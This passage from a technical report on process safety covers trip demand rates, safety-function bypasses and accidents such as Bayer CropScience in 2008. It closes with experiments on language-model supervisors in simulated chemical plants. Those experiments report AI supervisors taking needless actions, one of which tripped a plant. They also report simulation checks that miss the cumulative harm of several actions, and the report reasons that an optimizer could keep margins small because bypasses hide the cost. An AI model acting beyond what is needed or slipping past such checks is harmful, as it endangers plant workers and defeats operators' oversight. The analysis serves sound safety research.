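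According to King's argument, extra demands can do only limited harm, because once a function has several demands per test interval, a few more hardly change the hazard rate. But at 2.9 demands a year, the column's hazard rate is already about three quarters of its maximum, and almost all of that increase came from a change of 0.15 bar.

High-demand functions are unusual in process plants. King collected figures on 273 functions from specialists in oil and gas, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and 8 were in high-demand mode. *Assumed 10 Demands Per Year*, by an engineer at the functional safety consultancy exida, says that every company the engineer knows would redesign a process rather than accept ten demands a year. The two flare drums show that some plants do accept several, but those plants knew about the demands when they chose the safety function, whereas an optimizer can create demands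 years later.

### When the original analysis no longer holds

Engineers usually use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable a safety function must be. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, multiply that frequency by the failure probability of each independent layer, and compare the result with a tolerable frequency.

Goteti (2017), in *Key Performance Indicators (KPI) for installed SIS*, does this for a vessel with the same pressure settings as the column. The only starting event is a failure of ordinary pressure control once in ten years. The tolerable frequency of a serious injury is once in 10,000 years, so the protection must reduce the risk 1,000-fold. A relief valve with a failure probability of 0.01 provides a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of 10 for the trip. Goteti's trip, tested every two years, has a PFD of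 0.044 and provides a factor of almost 23. The expected injury frequency is then about once in 23,000 years, less than half the tolerable frequency.

The list of starting events doesn't include ordinary pressure variation, which would add little to the demand rate at 5σ. At 4σ, it adds 2.9 demands a year to the original 0.1. King's formula then gives about 0.042 unmet demands a year, and with the relief valve the calculated injury frequency is about once in 2,400 years. The analysis that justified the trip is now wrong by a factor of almost ten, and the plant misses its target by a factor of four.

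This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because LOPA treats each demand as an event that will become an accident unless some layer stops it. That is reasonable after a pump failure, but a random fluctuation that passes 3.75 bar usually reverses on its own. If the variation is Gaussian around 3.15 bar, only about one such excursion in 3,000 would reach the relief valve's 4.0 bar setting. A new analysis should separate the two kinds of demand and give the fluctuations less weight. It would also have to include the shorter time available after a pump failure.

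A similar change happened at a real refinery without any optimizer involved. Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, describes a process heater with a trip on low fuel-gas pressure. The original team expected a demand about once in 30 years, based partly on planned maintenance, and chose a level 1 function. Budget cuts later extended a gas filter's maintenance interval from three months to a year. The filter clogged and the heater tripped five times in five years. Staff had regularly tested all the safety equipment and changed none of it, but when an auditor redid the calculation with one demand a year, the required level was 3. The auditor might have missed this gap without checking the maintenance records.

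A supervisory optimizer is also outside the SIS, so its operators could change its limits, or retrain it, without anyone rerunning the LOPA.

exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* (2026) questions whether the original number deserved much trust in the first place. The demand rate in a design comes from a prediction of how often the hazardous event would occur without the safety function, and plants have no means of checking it before they start operating. If actual demands turn out to be more frequent, exida calculates that the hazard rate can exceed the tolerable limit by nearly ten times, even though the function meets its nominal design target. The paper recommends that designers never assume fewer demands than operating experience could confirm, for example one in ten years.

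Designers who followed this advice would assume 0.1 demands a year for the column instead of 0.033. Under Rice's formula, the higher rate would cover an increase of only about 0.03 bar in the average pressure. exida's floor guards against an optimistic guess at the design stage but provides little protection against an optimizer that keeps moving the operating point.

Confirming the demand rate in operation takes time too. Suppose the average pressure rises by 0.075 bar, which multiplies the demand rate by almost eleven, to 0.35 a year. The plant still has a 35% chance of going three years without a demand, in which case its records would look as good as before.

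### What plants have to count

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires plants to monitor the demand rate on each safety function and the cause of the demands, along with the cause and frequency of spurious trips. The clause, which Grone quotes, also requires the plant to analyse differences between expected and actual behaviour and to make changes where needed for safety. A plant that complies will therefore eventually notice the higher demand rate if an optimizer has raised it. To trace the increase to the optimizer, someone must record what the optimizer was doing before each demand, because recording the cause only as "high pressure" doesn't explain why the pressure was high.

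exida's *Are your SIS Performance Assumptions Realistic?* describes practical obstacles to such comparisons. Plants may not know a device's true operating hours, may have too few events for a statistical conclusion, or may combine data from different conditions. An optimizer adds to the last problem, because demands from the years before and after its installation belong to different operating conditions. A guideline from SINTEF covers the follow-up, with target values for indicators and a procedure for changing test intervals.

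The American Petroleum Institute (API) sets out a separate system of indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants in *Recommended Practice 754* (2021). The indicators fall into four tiers, with Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), designed to be consistent with API's system, puts near misses in Tier 3. In Goteti's vessel example, each high-pressure trip counts as a Tier 3 event, while a release through the relief valve may count as Tier 1 or 2, depending on the amount. An optimizer could therefore cause many more trips without changing a company's public figures, as long as the trips worked.

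IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015) also lists demands on safety-critical equipment separately from failures on demand. The number of demands shows how heavily the plant relies on its protection, while the number of failures shows whether that protection works.

Since demands are rare, Emerson recommends tracking how often and for how long a variable stays close to its limit. In the column, this is much faster than waiting for demands. The same 0.075 bar rise that could go undetected for three years increases the number of alarms from about 3 to 13 a month. Emerson prefers live values because compressed historian data can hide short excursions. If engineers raise the alarm setting along with the pressure, the alarm count may not change, so a fixed pressure is a better reference.

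### Trips as routine stops

Some plants use the trip for ordinary control. Vaudrey and de Salis (2017), in *Functional Safety*, report that operators filling a tank commonly wait for the high-level trip to stop the flow. They say operators had become used to relying on the safety system this way at Buncefield, the English fuel depot where an overfilled petrol tank led to an explosion in 2005.

If a tank is filled once a week and the operator relies on the trip to stop each fill, the trip has 52 demands a year. That is 520 times the rate for a designer who assumed one demand in ten years. The operator no longer provides an independent layer of protection before the trip, and each successful stop makes the habit look safer. By King's formula, the hazard rate is then close to the trip's failure rate, because the first dangerous failure will probably lead to an overflow within a week.

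An optimizer can reach the same result if high load earns more than an occasional trip costs. The first signs would be trips that cluster at the end of production runs, or a steam target that stays high while the pressure approaches 3.75 bar. Operators should treat either pattern as a fault in the optimizer, even when every trip works correctly.

Even a successful trip adds risk because it causes a shutdown and then a start-up. Vaudrey and de Salis note that industrial accidents are more common during both. They also warn that staff may bypass a safety function that interrupts production too often.

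### Can an optimizer lower the demand rate?

An optimizer that reduces variation can use only part of the improvement to move closer to the limit. Control Engineering describes such a case, in which a variable has an average of 1.0, a limit of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the margin is 3σ. Better control halves the standard deviation, and the average then moves to 1.2. The margin shrinks by a third, from 0.6 to 0.4, but it is now 4σ. If the variable crosses its average as often as before, Rice's formula gives 33 times fewer crossings of the limit. Tighter control may make the fluctuations faster, but even if the variable crossed its average twice as often, it would still cross the limit far less often than before.

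Muske and Finegan's ethanol column shows that variation can fall greatly on real equipment. If the average had moved only nine tenths as far, the margin would have been about 4σ, compared with 2.3σ under the old control. The plant would have kept most of the economic gain and had far fewer violations. The limit was a purity specification, though, and the measurements did not include a pump failure or other sudden event.

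In the invented column, halving σ to 0.075 bar allowed the average pressure to move from 3.000 to 3.375 bar. That move raised the total from both causes of demands from 0.046 to 0.20 a year. If the average rises only halfway, to about 3.19 bar, the margin is 7.5σ and ordinary variation causes practically no demands. The time available after a pump failure is then a little over 11 minutes, which gives 0.047 demands a year, almost the same as the original total. A smaller move would reduce the total further, to 0.013 if the pressure stayed at 3.00 bar.

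A faster response to failures would also help. If the optimizer detected the stopped pump and cut the steam itself, and this reduced the average recovery time from 3 to 1.5 minutes, the column could run at 3.375 bar with no more demands than before. This is plausible because Honeywell has reportedly predicted alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead. But an optimizer that runs every five minutes may act too late, and it needs a measurement that shows the pump has stopped.

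It is harder to establish whether optimizers lower the demand rate in practice. The published accounts of ENEOS Materials and Borouge report steam savings and projected efficiency gains, but no counts of demands on safety functions before and after the software took over. Plants that follow IEC 61511 should already have those counts.

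## Why do trips lead to bypasses, and what risk do bypasses add?

Trips lead to bypasses because a trip stops production and a bypass lets it continue. Staff have the strongest reason to bypass a safety function that trips often or without good cause. A short bypass during steady running, with someone watching the pressure instead, adds little risk, but a bypass during an upset can add a great deal because the safety function is much more likely to be needed.

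### Reasons for a bypass

The three legitimate reasons to bypass a safety function are to test it, to repair it, and to start up equipment that it would otherwise keep shut down. The plant should remove the bypass when that work is done.

Keeping production going through an upset is not a legitimate reason to bypass a trip. An operator might see the column pressure pass 3.6 bar on a hot afternoon and bypass the high-pressure trip to avoid losing the steam and several hours of product. The bypass disables the trip during the kind of event it is meant to stop.

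In practice, it can be unclear whether a bypass is justified. US offshore rules allow a bypass only while a safety device is temporarily out of service for start-up, maintenance or testing. The federal offshore regulator, BSEE (2025), inspected five production platforms run by five companies and found that the companies interpreted this rule differently. Several also allowed bypasses for "repair" and "troubleshooting", and their procedures did not define maintenance well. Troubleshooting is the hardest case to judge, because someone still looking for a fault doesn't yet know whether the sensor is wrong or the pressure really is high.

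### From nuisance trips to bypasses left in place

The platform operators told BSEE that they had kept some devices, including emergency shutdown devices at the boat landings, in bypass for long periods because waves and weather caused nuisance trips and alarms. One company allowed bypasses of up to 12 hours after only a conversation with a control room operator and the platform's manager.

Operators bypassed more than they had to because it was convenient. They liked a setting called "maintenance bypass" because it worked for start-up, maintenance and testing and prevented nuisance trips. But it disables everything a transmitter does. If one pressure transmitter serves both a low-pressure and a high-pressure trip, an operator who needs to bypass only the low-pressure trip during start-up loses the high-pressure trip as well.

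Some bypasses stayed in place because nobody knew about them. During construction work on a shut-down platform, a project team changed the safety system's program to bypass whole groups of devices. Nobody reversed the changes, and the platform went back into production with its safety system bypassed. Staff at several sites did not record bypasses properly on paper or electronically, and several data historians were not working. An optimizer that read bypass status from one of those historians would have received no useful data.

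BSEE gives no counts of trips or bypasses, and five platforms are too few to show how common these problems are. More numbers exist for machine guards, such as interlocked doors and light barriers. For *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) surveyed 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and permanently on 10%. The total for the chemical industry was 22.4%.

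| Finding in the German survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Respondents who named troubleshooting as a task for which workers most often defeat safeguards | 63.3% |
| Respondents who said workers often or permanently defeat movable guards | 45.4% |
| The same for light barriers and similar devices | 14.9% |
| Respondents who knew of a case in which a superior was aware | 50.7% |
| Machines with defeated safeguards where managers tolerate it | 33% |
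| Machines with defeated safeguards where they do not | 22.9% |

DGUV attributes the gap between movable guards and light barriers to how much each interferes with the work. That supports the general idea that people defeat protection that interrupts them. The percentages don't transfer to safety instrumented functions, which rarely interrupt anyone, and they are estimates from people who chose to answer a short questionnaire.

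Frequent trips don't always lead to a bypass. In Grone's account of a process heater with a clogged filter, staff replaced the filter after each trip, and he mentions no bypass.

Distrust can also outlast the conditions that justified it. Suppose a poor transmitter on the column causes five spurious trips a year. At the normal pressure of 3.00 bar, real demands come about once in 30 years, so more than 99% of trips are false, and operators reasonably learn to blame the transmitter. An optimizer then raises the average pressure to 3.15 bar, which increases real demands to 2.9 a year. Operators who still blame the transmitter for every trip will now be wrong 37% of the time, although neither the transmitter nor the trip has changed.

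### What IEC 61511 requires

The standard's clause on bypasses, reproduced in Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, permits continued operation with a bypassed safety function only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough, so the analysis must come before the bypass. The operator must also know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. A note suggests that designers consider enforcing the time limit and capping the number of bypasses active at once.

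The rules for ending a bypass should be in the design documents. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass Management System* quotes the requirement that the safety requirements specification include written procedures for controlling and clearing bypasses. The article also recommends that each shift review every active bypass with the next shift, and that any bypass past its time limit be escalated for a new decision.

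Kenexis bases the bypass time limit on the PFD calculation. Engineers enter a repair time for each device and a duration for each online test, and the plant should not exceed those times. The usual repair time is 72 hours. Kenexis's president, Ed Marszal, says this figure is based on a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon and isn't repaired until Monday's day shift.

The best compensating measure is another device that does the same job. If there isn't one, a person has to do it. According to Kenexis, that person needs a measurement to watch, a value at which to act, an action to take, and enough time to take it. On the column, a technician might watch a separate pressure gauge and close a hand valve in the steam line at 3.5 bar. After a cooling-water pump failure, the technician would have five minutes to do this before the pressure reached 3.75 bar. That is workable if the technician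 is standing at the valve, but not if they are also covering another unit.

Kenexis also treats a bypass as a temporary change to the plant that needs its own risk review and approval from instrument engineers, operations and management. The company sells software for this, but the advice doesn't depend on the product.

### The Port Arthur procedure

Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes how Total's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, replaced its paper bypass forms. The control room operator, the shift supervisor and the outside operator each held a copy, and the copies could show different statuses for the same bypass. The refinery switched to an electronic form and a database that lists, for each safety function, the other protection layers, the consequences of failure and the compensating measures to use.

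The procedure distinguishes three types of bypass:

- A *maintenance bypass* allows repair or routine testing while the unit runs.
- An *operational bypass* keeps the unit running after staff have confirmed an instrument fault.
- A *permissive bypass* lets a start-up continue when a trip is already active, until the measurements reach the values that allow a reset. Staff must then remove it immediately.

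Staff assess the risk and put control measures in place before applying any bypass other than a permissive bypass. In Deshpande's example, the high-level trip on a gasoline tank has failed. The operator must first verify that the fault is in the instrument and that the tank isn't too full. While the trip is bypassed, the operator checks that the right tank is lined up, compares the rise in level with the flow, and confirms that the batch fits in the remaining space. Filling stops if either level transmitter raises a fault alarm.

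Each bypass may last up to 60 hours, or five shifts. After that, a shift supervisor or superintendent can authorize "extended use" for a stated number of hours, based on a reassessment of the risk. When those hours run out, the refinery must adopt a long-term strategy of temporary measures or plant changes that protect as well as the original function did.

The procedure is strictest about upsets. Staff may never use a bypass when they don't know the cause of the upset, because they have no method of bringing the process back under control. If they know the cause and have a well-practised response, they may make "controlled" use of a bypass with the right approval. Deshpande adds that a history of poor reliability is not enough to assume an instrument is faulty, and that other signs have to confirm it.

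A supervisory optimizer makes the cause of an upset harder to establish. If the column's pressure rises because the optimizer has increased the steam target three times in 15 minutes, an operator who doesn't check the target may suspect the transmitter. The Port Arthur rule would forbid a bypass until someone had found the real cause. Deshpande doesn't discuss optimizers. He reports better communication between shifts but gives no counts of bypasses before and after the change.

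### How much risk a bypass adds

For a function with a PFD of 0.005, a bypass makes failure on demand 200 times more likely. To find the effect on the yearly average, add the fraction of the year spent in bypass. For one 60-hour bypass with no compensating measures,

PFD = 0.005 + 60 / 8,760 = 0.005 + 0.0068 ≈ 0.012

A single bypass as long as Port Arthur's procedure allows would therefore take this function out of safety integrity level 2, which requires an average probability of failure on demand below 0.01. The function reaches that limit after about 44 hours of bypass a year.

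Compensating measures greatly reduce the risk a bypass adds. If a person watching the pressure would fail to act in one demand out of ten, the bypass adds only 0.0007 to the PFD, which stays below 0.006. These figures hold only if the measure works for all 60 hours.

A limit on each bypass also doesn't limit the total. Four 60-hour bypasses a year would all comply with a 72-hour limit, but without compensating measures they would raise the PFD to about 0.032. Design calculations can include a 72-hour repair time with little effect on the PFD because they assume repairs are rare. If a device needs one repair in 50 years, the repair time adds 72 / 8,760 / 50, or less than 0.0002. A device that needs a repair every few months has the same 72-hour limit but adds far more.

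The number of unmet demands depends on the demand rate as well, and running at a smaller margin raises that rate steeply. With King's formula for the trip's own failures and one uncompensated 60-hour bypass a year, the column has the following record:

| Average pressure | Unmet demands with no bypass | Unmet demands with the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 bar | One in 6,000 years | One in 2,600 years |
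| 3.15 bar | One in 130 years | One in 36 years |

At the higher pressure, the 60 hours account for more than 70% of the unmet demands. The trip's failure rate limits the number of unmet demands in normal operation, but not during a bypass.

### When an upset causes both the demand and the bypass

These calculations assume that demands are as likely during a bypass as at other times. This probably overestimates the risk during a planned test, which technicians can schedule for when the process is stable, but greatly underestimates it when an upset is the reason for the bypass.

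Let b be the fraction of the year spent in bypass and r the demand rate during the bypass divided by the rate at other times. The share of demands that occur during a bypass is then

b × r / (b × r + 1 − b)

With b at 0.0068 and a PFD of 0.005 outside the bypass, the result depends heavily on r:

| Demand rate during the bypass | Share of demands during the bypass | Effective PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Half the rate at other times | 0.3% | 0.008 |
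| The same | 0.7% | 0.012 |
| 10 times | 6.5% | 0.069 |
| 50 times | 26% | 0.26 |

All four rows have the same 60 hours in the bypass log. The function still meets level 2 in the first row, but in the last it fails one demand in four, which exceeds level 1's limit of one in ten. A ratio of 50 is not extreme, because the column's demand rate rises 90-fold when its average pressure goes up by 0.15 bar. An operator who bypasses the trip only on afternoons when the pressure runs that high would have a higher ratio than the last row.

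*Order to Equinor following incident at Snorre B*, by the Norwegian regulator Havtil, describes how a shutdown led to bypasses on an Equinor platform off Norway in December 2020. An unstable level gauge caused a tank that removes gas from produced water to shut down. To steady the process and keep production running, staff overrode the automatic high-level shutdowns on that tank and on the flare knockout drum, a vessel that catches liquid before it can reach the flare. The liquid level in the drum then rose until it caused an emergency shutdown.

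The original fault was in an instrument, which is a legitimate reason to bypass that instrument. But the override also covered the drum, where the high level was real. Havtil objected that overriding safety functions during an incident removes the barriers meant to handle it, and ordered Equinor to review routines at its facilities. It also said that overriding a safety function to keep a process stable, as staff had done for the tank, breaks Norwegian rules. Those rules are stricter than Port Arthur's procedure, which can allow a bypass in an upset with a known cause. The Snorre B incident supports the stricter approach, since staff may know the cause of the first problem without knowing where the liquid will go next.

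### Bayer CropScience, 2008

The best-documented accident of this kind happened on 28 August 2008 at a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, when a vessel exploded, killing two workers and injuring eight other people. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes the events in detail.

The vessel, called the residue treater, destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by breaking it down in hot solvent. The reaction gives off heat, but it is safe if the vessel already contains enough solvent at about 135°C, because each small addition of methomyl then breaks down at once instead of building up. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough and circulating.

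The heater was too weak, and several operators told CSB that it could heat the solvent to only about 130°C. During start-ups, some of them therefore bypassed the temperature interlock, opened the feed valve by hand, and let the heat of the reaction warm the solvent the last few degrees. This had worked before, and operators got used to it. CSB chairman John Bresland told a congressional hearing that the practice was longstanding and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew about it.

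The August 2008 start-up differed from earlier ones in ways the operators had not noticed. They had not filled the treater with hot solvent, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed in a newly installed control system. The feed contained up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the design value. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock as usual, but this time the vessel was nearly empty and far too cold. When the methomyl broke down, the reaction ran away. The relief system could not relieve the pressure because its designers had assumed working interlocks and less than 2% methomyl in the vessel.

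At Bayer, bypassing the interlocks also invalidated the relief design, although layer of protection analysis treats the trip and the relief valve as independent. On the column, a relief valve sized on the assumption that the steam trip works could likewise be too small if the trip is bypassed.

A bypass upstream had removed a warning. Equipment faults had left too much solvent in the mixture, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. The extra liquid tripped a high-level interlock on the centrifuges that separated the crystals. A faulty relay was also tripping the centrifuges whenever two ran together, and operators thought the two problems were linked. They bypassed the level trip and ran the centrifuges by hand, which they could do because a supervisor's log-in had been left open, a common practice at the site during start-ups. The level trips were a symptom of the same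 faults that were sending concentrated methomyl to the treater, but the relay's nuisance trips made them look like nuisance trips too.

Port Arthur's procedure waives its risk form for permissive bypasses partly because the start-up procedure should already provide closer monitoring. That reasoning would not have held at Bayer, where staff had skipped the solvent fill, the heating and some of the sampling in their start-up procedure.

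CSB (2011) calls the deliberate override of the interlock a principal cause and says that pressure to resume production led to a premature start. The investigators also blame poor training, an incomplete check of the new control system and an inadequate hazard analysis. Neither the Bayer CropScience nor the Snorre B incident involved a learned optimizer. In both, people bypassed a safety function because it interfered with production.

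### How an optimizer can undo a compensating measure

Reducing the column's throughput is an obvious compensating measure. Suppose the optimizer has been running the column at 3.15 bar with a steam target of 20 tonnes an hour. Before a technician bypasses the high-pressure trip for a 60-hour repair, the operator lowers the target to 16 tonnes an hour, and the average pressure falls to 3.00 bar. The chance of a demand during the repair drops from 2% to about 0.02%.

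The optimizer receives no bypass status. Because production is below plan, it raises the target by 1 tonne an hour at each five-minute run, and the target is back at 20 tonnes an hour after 20 minutes. The column therefore spends more than 99% of the repair at the original demand rate. If a cooling-water pump stops, the technician watching the pressure has 12 minutes, instead of 15, before it reaches 3.75 bar.

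The bypass form still lists reduced throughput as a measure in place, and a supervisor reading it at shift change has no reason to doubt it. The reduction would have lasted if the operator had lowered the optimizer's upper limit on steam instead of the target.

Asking the control room to cut the steam target during a demand has the same weakness. Closing a hand valve avoids it because the optimizer doesn't control the valve.

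The monitoring clause that Grone quotes from IEC 61511 also covers failures of equipment in a compensating measure. If the compensating measure is a lower steam limit, the clause arguably covers the optimizer's settings too. A plant could then check the steam flow against the bypass form every hour, which would expose the problem on the first day.

### A loop from small margins to more bypasses

An optimizer could start a cycle of trips and bypasses without operating a bypass switch itself. If it runs the column with a smaller margin to the trip limit, the column trips more often and staff respond with more bypasses. During a bypass, no trips interrupt production, so restoring the margin would not increase the production the optimizer achieves. When staff remove the bypass, the trips start again.

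In this loop, risk grows faster than the demand rate. If each trip leads to h hours of bypass, then D demands a year lead to D × h hours, and the number of demands that arrive during a bypass is roughly

D × (D × h / 8,760) = D² × h / 8,760

Doubling the number of demands therefore quadruples the number that go unmet. With 12 hours of bypass after each trip, the column would have one unmet demand from this cause in well over half a million years at 3.00 bar, but one in about 87 years at 3.15 bar. These figures assume that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, so they understate the risk if the upset that caused the trip hasn't ended.

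The plant's records may look reassuring. If it runs 60 hours of bypass a year at 3.15 bar, and demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, it has an 82% chance of going ten years without a demand during a bypass. Each bypass that passes without a demand makes the next one easier to approve, much as earlier start-ups did at Bayer. The trip count will even improve, although the number of times the pressure crosses 3.75 bar will not.

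The links in this loop have very different support:

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller margin causes more demands | Rice's formula, and measured limit violations on real columns | Strong in direction, weak in size |
| More trips lead to more bypasses | Operators' explanations to BSEE, the centrifuges at Bayer, and the German survey by analogy | Moderate; no source measures bypasses per trip |
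| Bypasses stay longer than necessary | BSEE's inspections | Moderate; few sites and no counts |
| Staff see no penalty and repeat the bypass | Bayer's earlier start-ups | One well-investigated case |
| The optimizer keeps the margin small because bypasses hide the cost | The reward calculations for a learned optimizer | Inference only |

No published case shows the whole loop, and several things could stop it. When a trip acts, the column loses hours of production, and an optimizer that learns from this may move away from the limit before anyone considers a bypass. Engineers may tighten the optimizer's limits after the second trip. A well-controlled enable key and a supervisor who refuses to extend a bypass would also help.

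The loop is most likely where the people who approve bypasses and the people who maintain the optimizer don't compare records. An instrument technician sees a trip that acts too often, while a control engineer sees a column that makes more product than last year. If every bypass form recorded the steam target, the average pressure, and the number of trips in the previous month, either of them could notice that the trips and the extra production are connected.

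## How have AI supervisors behaved near trips in experiments?

In simulated plants, language-model supervisors have prevented most of the trips that would otherwise have happened, but have also caused a few new ones. No published study appears to follow an AI supervisor through a plant shutdown and restart, or to compare how it behaves when a trip is available and when it is bypassed.

Like the column's optimizer, these supervisors set targets for ordinary control loops, but their job is to handle faults and keep the plant running, not to make it earn more. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how AI reacts to an upset than of whether it would cause one by running close to a trip point.

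### Twenty faults in a simulated acetone plant

The plant in *OperAItor* makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a ten-tray distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of duty and standby pumps, as well as the eleven safety functions. The researchers, Vyas and Mercangöz of Imperial College London, wrote ten scenarios with one fault and ten with two or three. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 end in a plant stop.

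When monitoring software detects abnormal readings, a diagnosis step ranks the likely faults. A language model then proposes up to three commands, such as changing a loop's target, reducing the feed or starting a standby pump. The study compares five ways of checking each proposal before it reaches the plant:

- With *no check*, the first proposal that the control system can carry out goes ahead.
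- A *language-model judge* is a second call to the same model, which reviews the proposal.
- A *simulation* runs an exact copy of the plant 30 minutes ahead, with and without the proposed commands.
- *Fixed rules* test whether evidence, authority and operating procedure support the proposal.
- *Rules and simulation* adds a 30-minute simulation to the fixed rules.

The table gives the number of plant stops in the 20 scenarios. In the first row, the agent could decide again every five minutes while it still detected a fault. In the other rows, it decided only when something new happened, such as an alarm or a pump failure.

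| Model | No check | Judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B had 5 to 8 stops with event-driven decisions and a check, compared with 18 without an agent. Each model had 7 stops without the check, so most of the improvement came from having an agent. Each combination ran only once, so a difference between 5 and 7 stops may be chance.

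In seven scenarios, all with lost condenser cooling or a leaking reflux drum, nearly every configuration failed. Eight of the other eleven scenarios include a failed pump with a healthy standby, and starting the standby was much of what was needed to handle them. A simple rule could also start the standby, but the study has no rule-based supervisor for comparison.

Checking GPT-5 nano's proposals mattered more when it could intervene repeatedly. The simulation and the fixed rules each cut its stops from nine to five. The judge raised them to eleven, because it approved some proposals that led to trips and rejected others that could have helped.

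Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had 15 stops with the judge and 7 with the fixed rules. The rules may have helped mainly by getting the model to act. In the four scenarios with a single pump failure, the unchecked model did nothing, but under the fixed rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The rules required it to fill in a structured record of its evidence and reasons, and it received specific feedback when the record was wrong. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of blocking bad commands.

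An agent can also make a trip happen sooner. In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid from the column leaked. Without the simulation check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level target, so the level loop withdrew more liquid. The trip on low drum level came about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without an agent. With the check, the agent instead reduced the feed and the demand for reflux, and the drum held enough liquid until the leak ended.

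The simulated clock stopped while the agent was deciding, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could decide in time. After a reflux pump failure, the plant stops in about seven minutes. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took 405 seconds per decision on average, almost the whole seven minutes. GPT-5 nano with the fixed rules took 28 seconds.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

A second experiment includes a rule-based comparison, which the acetone study lacks. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have studied since 1993. The plant is unstable without control, and recycle streams connect its reactor, separator and stripper, so a change in one vessel can reach the others hours later.

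The basic control loops can handle five of the 13 scenarios by themselves, so the supervisor should do nothing. In another five, they let the reactor pressure reach its trip limit every time. In the last three, they can't bring the product to a new grade. Each scenario ran for 48 simulated hours with three different sets of measurement noise, giving 39 runs per configuration.

The language model could change nine setpoints, start one of four approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing. It could also switch on two groups of ready-made advanced loops, one that corrects the mix of reactants and one that overrides normal control as the process nears its limits. Full conventional control has both groups on from the start.

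| Supervisor | Trips in 39 runs | Runs with needless action, out of 15 | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Scripted rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

The models had three trips in 156 runs and acted in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action. Their prompt called for restraint, and they received a six-hour forecast of what would happen without action. The forecast was exact because the simulator started from the plant's true state and included the disturbance, so a lack of information about the process doesn't explain the needless actions.

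Only one of those 40 interventions tripped the plant, but it is the clearest case of a supervisor creating a demand. Basic control could handle the variation in feed composition, and reactor pressure was near normal. GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once and took five actions in less than six hours. Together, these actions caused a slow swing in the liquid levels, which drained the stripper to its low-level trip.

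In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, a conservative gate that blocks needless actions also had a drawback, cutting the share of time the supervisor ran the plant without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%.

Conventional control, which engineers had tuned for this plant, could run closer to the pressure limit without a trip, and it produced more. In the 15 runs where basic control trips, peak pressure averaged 2,797 kPa under full conventional control and 2,774 kPa under Sonnet-5 at high effort, against a trip point of 3,000 kPa. Sonnet-5 kept the slightly larger margin by feeding about 19% less reactant. Over all 39 runs, the language models made 6% to 12% less product than conventional control.

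These counts don't show that any configuration is safe. Even if the runs were independent, zero trips in 39 runs would be compatible with a true trip rate of up to about 7% per run, at 95% confidence. The runs aren't fully independent, because each scenario appears three times.

### Checks that look at one action at a time

Alhazmi also screened every proposal. Most actions had to pass a six-hour simulation as well as fixed limits, but these checks did not catch any of the three trips. Each trip involved the liquid level in the stripper, which can take many hours to respond. In the GLM-5.2 run described above, the trip came almost seven hours after the last action, beyond the simulated period.

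The paper's failure analysis says that the checker rejected no proposals in any of the three runs that tripped, but the paper's own count contradicts this. The checker, a six-hour simulation, rejected only two proposals in the whole study, both in the run where Sonnet-5 at low effort tripped the plant, so the claim can be true only of the two GLM-5.2 runs. The main criticism of the checker still holds, because every action Sonnet-5 carried out had passed the check, and together those actions overfilled the stripper.

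The simulation checker vetoed none of the 468 decisions made by Sonnet-5 at high effort. When Alhazmi removed the checker, the model still completed all 39 runs without a trip. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the checker protected the plant from this model.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found a related weakness on a simulated distillation column. In 60% of runs, the column's product drifted away from specification and the language model adopted each drifted value as its new target. A check using a 30-minute simulation accepted the first of these targets because each one looked stable. It blocked later ones, which greatly reduced the final error, but it then held the column at the last accepted target, which had already drifted, and rejected the model's attempt to return to the specification. A one-line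 change to the prompt removed the problem.

The combined check in *OperAItor* could allow the same kind of drift on the invented column. It rejects a proposal if the simulation predicts a trip, or if the proposal uses up too much margin compared with doing nothing. The margin is scaled to be 1 at the normal value and 0 at the trip point. For column pressure P in bar,

m = (3.75 − P) / 0.75

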